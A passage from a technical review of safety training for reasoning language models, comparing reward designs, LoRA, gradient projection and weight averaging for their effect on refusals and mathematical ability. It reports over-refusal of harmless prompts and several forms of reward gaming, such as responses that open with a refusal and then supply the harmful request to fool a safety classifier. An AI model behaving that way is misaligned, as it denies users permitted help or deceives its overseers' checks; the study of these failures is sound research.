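| Llama, original | 444 | – | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Llama, no helpfulness term | 183, 283 | 22.7, 34.1 | 4.0, 15.3 | 25.6, 15.7 |
| Llama, helpfulness term | 316, 307 | 59.4, 53.2 | 1.7, 3.3 | 42.8, 22.9 |
| Qwen, original | 432 | – | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen, no helpfulness term | 171, 221 | 16.8, 19.7 | 5.3, 4.7 | 47.8, 76.9 |
| Qwen, helpfulness term | 301, 297 | 44.1, 46.5 | 2.7, 11.7 | 70.2, 26.6 |

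Without the helpfulness term, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions shrank by 59% in one run and 36% in the other, even though most of the training prompts were harmless and the reward penalised refusal. A judge model usually preferred the original answers. Adding the helpfulness term restored about half of the lost length in the first run and a seventh in the second. It also made Llama's answers better than the originals, though they were still shorter.

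One reason the responses didn't fully return to their original length may be that training cut every response off at 512 tokens. Many of the original models' answers were probably longer than that, and a helpfulness judge is likely to mark down an unfinished answer.

The helpfulness term did not reliably reduce over-refusal. When it was added, Llama refused more of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in both runs, while Qwen refused more in one run and far fewer in the other. The term's effect on refusals is unclear because there were only two runs per reward and they differed so much.

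GRPO may also turn tiny differences in Jev's scores into strong training signals. Suppose all eight responses to a harmful prompt are safe refusals. Jev gives the four bare refusals a 1% chance of being harmful, and the four that discuss the request before declining a 3% chance. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the bare refusals get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The TARS reward avoids this by giving every answer with a harm score below 0.1 the same reward. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether this amplification shortened their models' answers. In their Llama runs without the helpfulness term, at least 70% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards, so it could have happened only in the remaining groups.

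### Runs that got worse before they got better

Two of the Llama runs became much less safe partway through training. In one, GPT-4o-mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on every response to a harmful prompt. Attack success on HarmBench rose from 28.7% before training to 73.0% at step 100, then fell to 1.7% by step 200 and finished at 7.7%. In the other run, GPT-4o-mini judged only the responses Jev was unsure about. Attack success reached 51.0% at step 100 and finished at 2.3%.

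Yes-or-no rewards give GRPO little to learn from, because all eight responses to a prompt often get the same verdict. When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's own probabilities to 0 or 1, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave no training signal. All the learning from those prompts then comes from the few groups with mixed verdicts, which could make training erratic. But the runs with rounded rewards never became as unsafe during training as the two bad runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the random seed or both may have caused the two bad runs, but they did not determine the cause.

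Neither of these runs included the helpfulness term, so they aren't evidence that rewarding helpfulness destabilises training. They do show why a developer should test several checkpoints, since testing only the last one can miss a period in the middle of training when the model was dangerous.

### Scoring help on harmful prompts too

OpenAI's safe-completion training removes full marks for a bare refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 this way. One model scores how well an answer keeps to the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores how much it helps, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

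$$r = h\cdot s$$

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The table applies this distinction to the request about stealing wallets, using made-up scores.

| Answer | Safety $s$ | Helpfulness $h$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on where to find help with money | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
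| Remark that wallets are usually made of leather | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview of pickpocketing with slightly too much detail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Step-by-step tips for pickpockets | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The TARS reward would give the first three answers 1 each. This reward gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which rewards the model for responding to the particular request. One fixed sentence can't offer relevant alternatives both to someone asking about pickpocketing and to someone asking about explosives.

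However, both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so a model that skipped its reasoning and still wrote a good refusal would lose no reward. OpenAI encourages reasoning in an earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, using example traces in which the model consults the written safety policy and then chooses among a direct answer, a partial answer at a safe level of detail, and a refusal with alternatives.

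The method mainly targets dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 gave full details when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

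To test the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained one version of a model similar to o4-mini to refuse and another to use safe completion. The two versions had the same architecture and were otherwise trained on the same data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the refusal version's, on a scale from 1 to 4.

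Part of that gain follows from the scale. A hard refusal scores 1 by definition, safety education scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3, so a model trained to add alternatives to its refusals was bound to score higher. The human ratings are stronger evidence because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and judged the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal model's.

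The two versions in the experiment differed in both their fine-tuning examples and their reward, so the results don't show how much the product formula contributed. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's shorter account, says that both the chat and reasoning versions of GPT-5 received this training. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. That comparison is between two complete models, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward either.

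### Rewarding the trace

Unlike the rewards described so far, some newer ones give a model credit for thinking about a harmful request. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a judge's score by a format check that requires a complete reasoning trace before the answer. Its stated aim is to preserve long reasoning. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) includes a penalty for leaving out the reasoning, and Sun and colleagues' *SAVeR²* also checks that the trace and the answer agree.

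*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a reward that is higher the earlier a trace identifies the harm in a request, and zero if it never does. An empty trace therefore doesn't earn this reward. But a model could earn it by opening every trace on a suspicious request with the same warning.

Kim and Kumar take the opposite approach, which they call competing rewards. They reward the reasoning trace for exploring a harmful reading of the request and the final answer for being safe. The idea comes from mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong approach, notice the mistake and recover. They hope that a model which has practised recovering from harmful thoughts will have less need to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

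On a harmful prompt, the moderation service scores the trace and the answer separately. If $m$ is the highest harm score in any category, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{trace}}=\min(m_{\text{trace}},\,0.3),\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-m_{\text{answer}}$$

The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive to make the trace more and more harmful. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a preference model's score and a score for not refusing. The formula doesn't directly reward finding a benign reading, so the model has to learn that skill from the harmless prompts or as a side effect.

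Kim and Kumar's first version added the trace and answer rewards together and applied the sum to every token. The answers quickly became safe, but the traces kept getting more harmful. The harmful traces also spread to ordinary prompts, where they made the answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar then left out responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The traces became less harmful, because in these models a safe answer usually follows a safe trace.

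Giving the trace and the answer separate advantages worked. Suppose six of eight traces explore the harmful reading far enough to receive a reward of 0.3, and the other two are empty and receive 0. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the exploring traces get an advantage of +0.58 and the empty ones get −1.73. The two bare refusals can still get credit for their safe answers, but GRPO makes the model less likely to end the trace immediately.

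This method produced SEAR-1.5B, whose weights are the average of four training runs. Kim and Kumar measured how often the model resisted two kinds of attack and how often it answered harmless prompts that look harmful, then combined the two rates $a$ and $b$ as $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930. Models trained on the same data scored 0.892 when the reward covered only the answer and 0.910 when the two rewards were added together. A model that refuses everything would score 0.707, so these gaps are larger than they would seem on a scale starting at 0. Unequal rates also score higher than equal rates with the same average, so a model with rates of 1.0 and 0.8 would outscore one with two rates of 0.9.

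Kim and Kumar also forced models to continue from a harmful opening that another model had written. On ClearHarm, SEAR's final answers scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the answer-only reward and 0.894 for the summed reward. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding harmful exploration, and separating the advantages added only 0.007. The same moderation service supplied both the training reward and this test score, so the score may favour models trained to satisfy that service.

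A model could game a reward like this by writing unrelated toxic text before every refusal. To check for that, Kim and Kumar showed a judge model each trace with ten possible prompts, and the judge consistently picked the right one. The traces are therefore about the request, but this test doesn't show whether they influence the decision, which was the concern behind calling earlier models' reasoning a rubber stamp.

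### Padding and leaks

A model can exploit a helpfulness judge by writing longer answers if the judge mistakes length for quality. This didn't happen in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Llama trained with the helpfulness term gave answers about 30% shorter than the original model's, and the judge still preferred them. However, the judge was a language model, and nobody checked its preferences against people's.

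Harmful detail is a more serious concern. In the product reward example, the overview with slightly too much detail earned 0.4 and the bare refusal only 0.1. A model that hasn't yet learned to write useful refusals would get more reward for such an overview than for refusing outright. OpenAI's fine-tuning stage should reduce this risk because it shows the model useful refusals before RL begins. Even so, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal model to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably less severe. Human reviewers did rate a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe, but that figure covers all the prompts they saw, not only the malicious ones.

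Adding the scores creates a similar problem, because the result depends on their weights. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model that handles images and text swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance when the weights for safety and the over-refusal penalty were nearly equal. The final design sets them to 1.0 and 0.3.

Any of these rewards can also fail when the safety judge makes mistakes. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, some responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. In one run, the share of responses to harmful prompts that WildGuard confidently rated safe but a second judge rated harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Such a response could score well for both safety and helpfulness under a product reward.

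A stronger judge may not be enough to fix this. In an audit of two Jev-trained runs, Jev had confidently passed ten responses that human annotators marked as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. The ten responses may have been borderline, since the two annotators didn't agree that any of them was harmful.

Training with competing rewards is designed to put harmful material in the trace. Kim and Kumar print a trace from SEAR that contains a plan to blackmail someone, followed by a refusal. A company that normally shows traces to users would need to hide or filter them, even if every final answer were safe.

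### Does mathematics survive?

Fewer refusals don't show that mathematical ability survives, and few of these experiments test it.

| Reward | Can a bare refusal earn full marks on a harmful prompt? | General reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| TARS (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Three tests at one mixing ratio, compared with the original chat model |
| Jev with a helpfulness term (Lee and colleagues) | Nearly | None |
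| Safe completion (Yuan and colleagues) | No | None in the controlled comparison |
| Competing rewards (Kim and Kumar) | For the answer, but not for the trace | Average of five tests, compared only with other RL rewards |

Kim and Kumar's comparison is the most useful of these, because the training data and the starting model stayed the same while the reward changed. SEAR had a higher average than the models trained with the answer-only and summed rewards across GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the reading test SQuAD. The form of the reward may therefore affect abilities outside safety. But Kim and Kumar don't compare SEAR with the model before RL, so we can't calculate its safety tax. A gain in reading could also offset a loss in mathematics in the five-test average. Like the TARS models, SEAR comes from a small chat model that had never learned to reason at length about mathematics.

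For models that had learned to reason, the best evidence comes from two sets of runs covered earlier. R1-7B's reasoning average rose slightly when Jia and colleagues used a preference model as the reward, while similar models lost a few points with Sun and colleagues' safe-or-unsafe reward. The two teams used different algorithms, data and tests, so the reward may not explain the difference. If it does, a richer reward prevents only that small loss, whereas over-refusal leaves much more room for improvement.

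## Limits on how the weights may change

A developer can restrict how the weights change during training instead of changing the prompts or the reward. If learning to refuse requires only a small set of changes to the weights, blocking all other changes might preserve the model's mathematical ability. This approach targets the third premise because it aims to stop a habit learned on harmful prompts from spreading.

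### A penalty on the wrong prompts

GRPO's KL penalty is a restriction of this kind, but in harmful-only training it covers only responses to harmful prompts. In the earlier toy example, training raised the score for skipping the reasoning by 8 on harmful prompts ($a+b$) and by 4 on mathematics ($a$), where the chance of skipping reached 12%. If a KL penalty limited the rise in $a+b$ to 2, $a$ would rise by only 1, and the chance of skipping on mathematics would reach 0.7%. The penalty would protect mathematics, but only by preventing three-quarters of the change on harmful prompts. If instead $a$ rose by 4 while $b$ fell by 4, the penalty would be zero because responses to harmful prompts would stay the same, but the chance of skipping on mathematics would still reach 12%.

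Niu and colleagues found a trade-off like this when they trained two chat models on safety data with GRPO. Without the penalty, the models became much safer but lost a lot of general ability. With $\beta=0.1$, a hundred times DeepSeek's setting, they kept that ability but gained much less safety.

In other experiments, the penalty had little benefit. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions with a reverse-KL penalty at three strengths. A weak penalty barely changed forgetting, and a stronger one could slow learning without restoring the earlier abilities. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty from GRPO caused no extra forgetting over a sequence of tasks, although training later became unstable.

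These results are compatible because RL on ordinary tasks causes little forgetting, so a penalty has little to prevent, while a safety reward that accepts bare refusals can do more damage. Shenfeld and colleagues found that drift on the training prompts predicts forgetting, so a KL penalty on harmful prompts can protect mathematical ability. However, they also found that reducing drift with a penalty reduces what the model learns.

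### Training with low-rank updates

A weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns contains 70 million numbers, and full fine-tuning can change every one of them independently. LoRA freezes the matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. At rank 1, training adjusts only 19,000 numbers for this matrix. The update then depends on a single direction in the layer's input and changes the output along a single direction.

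In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had produced the largest safety taxes. They trained R1-7B, R1-8B and DeepSeek's 14B distilled model, either updating all the weights for five epochs or using rank-1 LoRA for ten. After every epoch, they tested the models on AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming tasks, with eight answers per question and a high limit of 32,768 tokens.

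Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original. Small losses remained, including on AIME and programming for the 14B model, while R1-7B improved on some tests. Higher LoRA ranks had no clear advantage. Training only the middle 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers worked nearly as well as training all of them, and better than training only early or late layers.

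The result shows that harmful-only training on short, uniform refusals doesn't have to ruin reasoning. Low-rank updates may not be the only way to avoid the damage, though, because both methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw reasoning decline under full fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would include full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

The programming tests give some evidence about whether the models lost the ability or only refused to use it. The standard test program started each answer with words announcing a Python script that solved the problem. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening because it helped the fully fine-tuned models by making them write code when they would otherwise often refuse. It also made the original reasoning models skip their thinking, which they suspect explains the oddly low programming score that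 Jiang and colleagues reported for the original R1-7B. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't say how much the opening raised the fine-tuned models' scores, but if it turned refusals into working programs, some of the apparent loss was only refusal.

### When a low rank should work

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified linear model. A weight matrix starts out perfect at an old task, such as reasoning, and then learns a new one, such as refusal, whose inputs lie in different directions. The new task's data also contain slight noise in the old task's directions. Any nonzero weights for those directions turn the noise into errors, so full training eventually sets them to zero, and the model completely forgets the old task.

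LoRA allows only $r$ independent changes. If the new task requires $r_{\text{new}}$ of them, the surplus is $\Delta=r-r_{\text{new}}$, and training uses the surplus to erase the old task's strongest directions. Apart from a small remainder, the damage to the old task is at most

$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{d_{\text{old}}},\qquad d_{\text{old}}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $C$ is the error of a model that has completely forgotten the old task, and the $\sigma$ values are the strengths of the directions the task uses, strongest first. With 100 equally strong directions, $d_{\text{old}}$ is 100, and a surplus of 1 causes at most 1% of the maximum damage. With three directions of strengths 3, 1 and 1, $d_{\text{old}}$ is 11/9, and the same surplus can cause 82% of the maximum damage. If the rank is too low, however, the model can't fully learn the new task.

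LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is narrow and the old ability is broad. Safety may well be narrow, since earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control refusal. Reasoning is plausibly broad. To test whether LoRA does worse when the old ability is narrower, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests and measured how well it still followed instructions on three language tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. They suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning, but they didn't count them for either ability. The model was also far smaller than the others, which could explain the failure just as well.

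### Safety data alone or a mixture

LoRA did protect instruction following in larger chat models. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models on two datasets. The first contained 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, and the second added 12,000 general instructions, for a mixing ratio λ of 0.25. They updated all the weights with each dataset, and also trained LoRA on the first dataset only. The table gives results in percent.

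| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
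| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety only | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Full, mixed | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety only | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

For Qwen and Llama, LoRA without general data preserved mathematical ability better than full training on the mixture and stopped more jailbreaks. Mistral kept slightly more of its knowledge and mathematical ability with full training on the mixture, but was much easier to jailbreak than with LoRA. Adding general data recovered most of the mathematical ability Llama had lost but almost none of Qwen's, so general instructions aren't a dependable substitute for training on reasoning.

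The MMLU scores of 9.3% and 6.3% are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so lost knowledge alone can't explain them. Mou and colleagues read some responses and found that the models frequently refused harmless instructions. Both models also kept most of their programming ability, with HumanEval scores falling by only one or two points. Much of the ability they seemed to lose was probably still present but hidden.

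With LoRA, chat quality, scored out of 10, barely changed for Qwen (7.65 to 7.64) and fell slightly for Llama (7.43 to 7.31) and Mistral (6.55 to 6.20). Mistral scored 3.08 after full training on safety data alone. LoRA can evidently protect instruction following, so model size is a more likely explanation for the 1.5B model's failure.

The experiment also fits poorly with the theory's prediction that damage grows with surplus rank. Mou and colleagues found that very low ranks reduced general performance slightly more than higher ranks did, while very high ranks weakened the safety gain.

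They attribute LoRA's success to the direction of its updates. The main input directions of these updates overlapped little with those of the original weights. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Smaller weight changes don't explain LoRA's success, because in most layers it changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did.

That explanation is incomplete at best. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that the difference in overlap was sometimes small in the reasoning models. When they removed the part of each LoRA update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights, the trade-off improved on three tests and got slightly worse on another. If overlap were the main cause of the remaining damage, removing it should have helped more consistently.

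### Removing the conflict from each step

LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can move, but it doesn't check whether those directions harm reasoning. The projection method in SAVeR² checks this at every step by comparing the safety gradient $g_s$ with a reasoning gradient $g_r$. As in the rehearsal formula, the two conflict when their inner product $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ is negative.

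Sun and colleagues replace $g_s$ with the closest vector $\tilde g_s$ that doesn't conflict:

$$\min_{\tilde g_s}\lVert\tilde g_s-g_s\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\tilde g_s,g_r\rangle\ge0$$

If there is no conflict, $\tilde g_s=g_s$. If there is, the closest allowed vector lies where the inner product is exactly zero, and the shortest route there runs along $g_r$. So $\tilde g_s=g_s+\mu g_r$ for some positive $\mu$. Setting the inner product with $g_r$ to zero gives

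$$\langle g_s,g_r\rangle+\mu\lVert g_r\rVert^2=0,\qquad \mu=-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}$$

Take a safety gradient of $(1,-2)$ and a reasoning gradient of $(1,1)$. Their inner product is $1-2=-1$, and $\lVert g_r\rVert^2=2$, so $\mu=0.5$ and

$$\tilde g_s=(1,-2)+0.5\,(1,1)=(1.5,-1.5)$$

The new vector's inner product with $(1,1)$ is zero. Its inner product with the original safety gradient is 4.5, down from 5 before the projection, so a small step still makes 90% as much progress on safety. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projected vector would be zero.

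To preserve more of the safety gradient, Sun and colleagues sample a pool of reasoning problems at each step and compute $g_r$ only from those that conflict least with safety. This can remove protection from the problems that conflict most. Suppose one problem has the gradient $(1,1)$ and another has $(2,0.5)$, whose inner product with the safety gradient is +1. If the method keeps only the second problem, it detects no conflict and leaves the safety step unchanged, even though that step makes the model worse at the first problem.

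It is also unclear how much reasoning rehearsal the training included. The main description adds $\beta g_r$, the rehearsal term, to every step, but the published pseudocode updates the weights with the projected safety gradient alone.

### SAVeR²'s reward and results

The method also changes the reward for harmful prompts, which is the sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

- whether the trace explicitly assesses the request's safety;
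- whether the response is free of harmful content;
- whether the trace and the answer agree;
- whether the answer gives constructive advice.

GPT-4o assigns the scores, using guidelines that another model writes for each prompt. Under the published grading instructions, an empty trace followed by "I'm sorry" would get half a point for a harmless trace, half a point for a safe answer and probably little else.

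Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful prompts with written-out safety reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of harmful prompts, reasoning problems and harmless prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 for the smaller models and 0.01 for the full R1. The table gives the results in percent. The first two columns come from Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that scores the trace separately from the answer. The last column is the average of five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, except for R1, where it is the MMLU score alone.

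| Model | Safe answers | Traces that handle the risk properly | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.0 → 95.8 | 11.0 → 30.6 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7B | 71.8 → 98.9 | 24.6 → 77.9 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14B | 85.1 → 99.8 | 38.4 → 76.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |
| R1 (671B) | 94.6 → 98.8 | 38.0 → 73.0 | 86.6 → 85.3 |

The safety gains were large. Average response length rose slightly during training, so there was no sign of refusal collapse. General ability hardly changed at any model size. The method also worked on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model from another family, and its MATH-500 score fell from 95.4% to 95.0%.

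It's much less certain that the projection is responsible. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%. These differences amount to about twelve mathematics problems and two programming problems, and could be due to chance. Removing the projection also lowered the combined score on Beyond Safe Answers from 78.0 to 68.7. The theory doesn't predict this, because a projection can only reduce the immediate safety gain of a step. Keeping the projection but leaving out the reasoning data gave the same MATH-500 score as removing the projection, and a lower LiveCodeBench score of 30.1%.

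The projection protects performance on the reasoning problems it uses, but refusals of harmless requests need separate treatment. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of the prompts in three sets of harmless requests. After SAVeR² training without harmless prompts, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training, with a reward for answering them, reduced this to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

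### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

NSPO, the method of Niu and colleagues, requires no reasoning problems during training. Before training, the researchers run 1,000 samples of general text through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer. They collect these inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. A layer with weights $W$ turns them into $WK$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

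$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

The layer's outputs for the recorded inputs stay exactly the same. If every layer meets this condition, each passes unchanged values to the next, so the whole model produces the same outputs for the sampled text as before.

The updates that satisfy the condition form the null space of $K$. To find it, Niu and colleagues compute the matrix $KK^\top$ and decompose it into directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the recorded inputs' components are in that direction. They discard directions with eigenvalues above $5\times10^{-4}$ and project every safety gradient onto the rest.

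NSPO's arithmetic resembles SAVeR²'s. Suppose a layer has one output, the recorded input is $(1,1)$ and the safety gradient is $(1,-2)$. The projection again gives $(1.5,-1.5)$, which doesn't change the output for that input. The methods differ when there is no conflict. SAVeR² would leave a gradient of $(2,1)$ unchanged because its inner product with $(1,1)$ is positive. NSPO would reduce it to $(0.5,-0.5)$, since the output must not change in either direction.

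Niu and colleagues use this projection instead of a KL penalty. They trained two chat models on 11,000 safety examples with a safety classifier as the reward. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 7.5 → 0.2 | 13.8 → 0.5 |
| Successful attacks, Sorry-Bench | 34.2 → 16.8 | 41.9 → 19.5 |
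| GSM8K | 75.4 → 76.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 → 27.1 | 74.8 → 75.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.7 → 5.0 | 37.8 → 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 → 13.4 | 24.1 → 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval, answers preferred | 96.2 → 93.2 | 94.4 → 94.3 |

The mathematics samples used for the projection came from GSM8K, so GSM8K is an easy test. Scores on the harder MATH and OlympiadBench also held up, which suggests that the protection extends beyond the sampled problems. This is the clearest case of RL on safety data alone preserving mathematical ability, because GRPO without the projection or the KL penalty noticeably damaged the same models. But neither model writes long reasoning traces, and none of the seven general tests measures over-refusal.

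### How far the guarantees reach

Both projection methods come with proofs, but the proofs cover less than the word "guarantee" suggests. Sun and colleagues show that under SAVeR² the safety tax is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\lVert\tilde g_{s,t}+\beta g_{r,t}\rVert^2$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $L$ limits how sharply the reasoning loss can curve. The projection removes the damage proportional to the learning rate and leaves the damage proportional to its square. For gradients of a given size, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would move the weights the same distance and halve the bound. Since nobody knows $L$ for a large model, developers can't use the formula to calculate how many points of accuracy are at risk.

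Like rehearsal, the first-order protection acts late. At the minimum of the reasoning loss, $g_r$ is zero, so no safety step counts as a conflict until the model has already got slightly worse. In practice, $g_r$ comes from a small sample of problems, so a step that is harmless on average for the sample can still damage other skills. The 7B model's drop of ten problems out of 166 on LiveCodeBench may be an example, but it could also be chance.

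NSPO's guarantee holds however far the weights move, because the outputs for the sampled text stay the same as long as $\Delta K$ is exactly zero. But it covers only the sampled inputs. For example, if every sampled input has the form $(1,1,0)$, the update $(1,-1,5)$ has no effect on their outputs, but it changes the output for a new problem with the input $(1,1,0.2)$ by 1.

Even for the sampled text, the protection is approximate. Real inputs use almost every direction a little, so Niu and colleagues have to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Raising the cutoff for this made the models safer but less capable. Using 2,000 samples instead of 500 protected more ability but left less room for safety training. NSPO makes the trade-off between safety and ability much milder but doesn't remove it.

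The optimiser can weaken both guarantees. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so it may change the direction of a projected gradient. For example, the vector $(2,-1)$ doesn't conflict with a reasoning gradient of $(1,2)$, because their inner product is 0. If Adam rescales it to $(1,-1)$, the inner product becomes −1 and the two conflict.

### Averaging the weights before and after

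Developers can also train without any restriction and undo part of the change afterwards. Averaging the original weights $\theta_0$ with the trained weights $\theta$ gives

$$(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta=\theta_0+\alpha(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side shows that averaging keeps the direction of the change but makes it smaller. If the damage to an ability grows with the square of the change's size, halving the change leaves a quarter of the damage. The model may still refuse harmful requests if training had pushed it well past the point where it begins to refuse.

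In their 2023 study of the alignment tax, Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA, and distillation towards the original model's outputs. The other methods reduced forgetting but gave up much of the reward, and averaging had the best trade-off between the two at almost every setting. Averaging also beat a KL penalty, and it beat replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed data as RLHF data.

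Lin and colleagues attribute this to features that the two models share. If the models use somewhat different clues for similar tasks, their average can draw on more clues and fail less often. The bottom layers handle basic features that many tasks need, and averaging only those layers improved both the reward and performance on language tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with a separate ratio for each of three groups of layers. They recommend an average ratio of $\alpha=0.2$, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the change. This version raised the chat model Zephyr-7B-β's reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred its answers from 8.1% to 9.3%. It reduced the alignment tax but did not eliminate it, and the tests included no mathematics.

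More recent research has averaged the weights of reasoning models, mostly to control how long they think. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) reports that behaviour changes smoothly and predictably as the weights move from an ordinary chat model's to a reasoning model's. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports a more abrupt change in Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, whose performance rose rapidly as the reasoning model's share went from 0.6 to 0.7. If safety training has made a model stop thinking, a small change in the averaging ratio might therefore restore much of its reasoning, or very little.

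Averaging can also do serious damage. *ReasonAny* (2026) combines a reasoning model with a separately trained safety model. At 14B parameters, plain linear merging scored 50.6% on GSM8K, compared with the reasoning model's 86.4%. A more selective merge scored 85.4% and matched the safety model on a test of attacks. In a setup closer to Lin and colleagues', *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) averages a fine-tuned image-judging model with its own starting point. This did not restore the model's lost visual reasoning at any ratio.

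None of these experiments involves averaging the weights of a reasoning model with those of its safety-trained version, then measuring the averaged model's mathematical ability, refusals and harmful answers. Anyone with both sets of weights could run this test without further training.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data beyond the safety data | Cost | Tested after safety training on |
|---|---|---|---|
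| KL penalty | None | Steps take 34–37% longer | Chat models |
| LoRA | None | Half as many processors as full fine-tuning, but twice the epochs | Reasoning models, 7B–14B |
| SAVeR² | Reasoning problems with checkable answers | Extra gradients at every step, plus a strong grading model | Reasoning models, 1.5B–671B |
| NSPO | 1,000 general samples, used once | Steps take 5–8% longer | Chat models, 7B–8B |
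| Averaging | Test problems to choose the ratio | No further training | Chat models |

Niu and colleagues compared the step times of GRPO with a KL penalty, GRPO without one, and NSPO. NSPO was faster than GRPO with the penalty because it doesn't have to run a reference model on every response. NSPO's projection matrices raised peak memory from 69 gigabytes to about 72.

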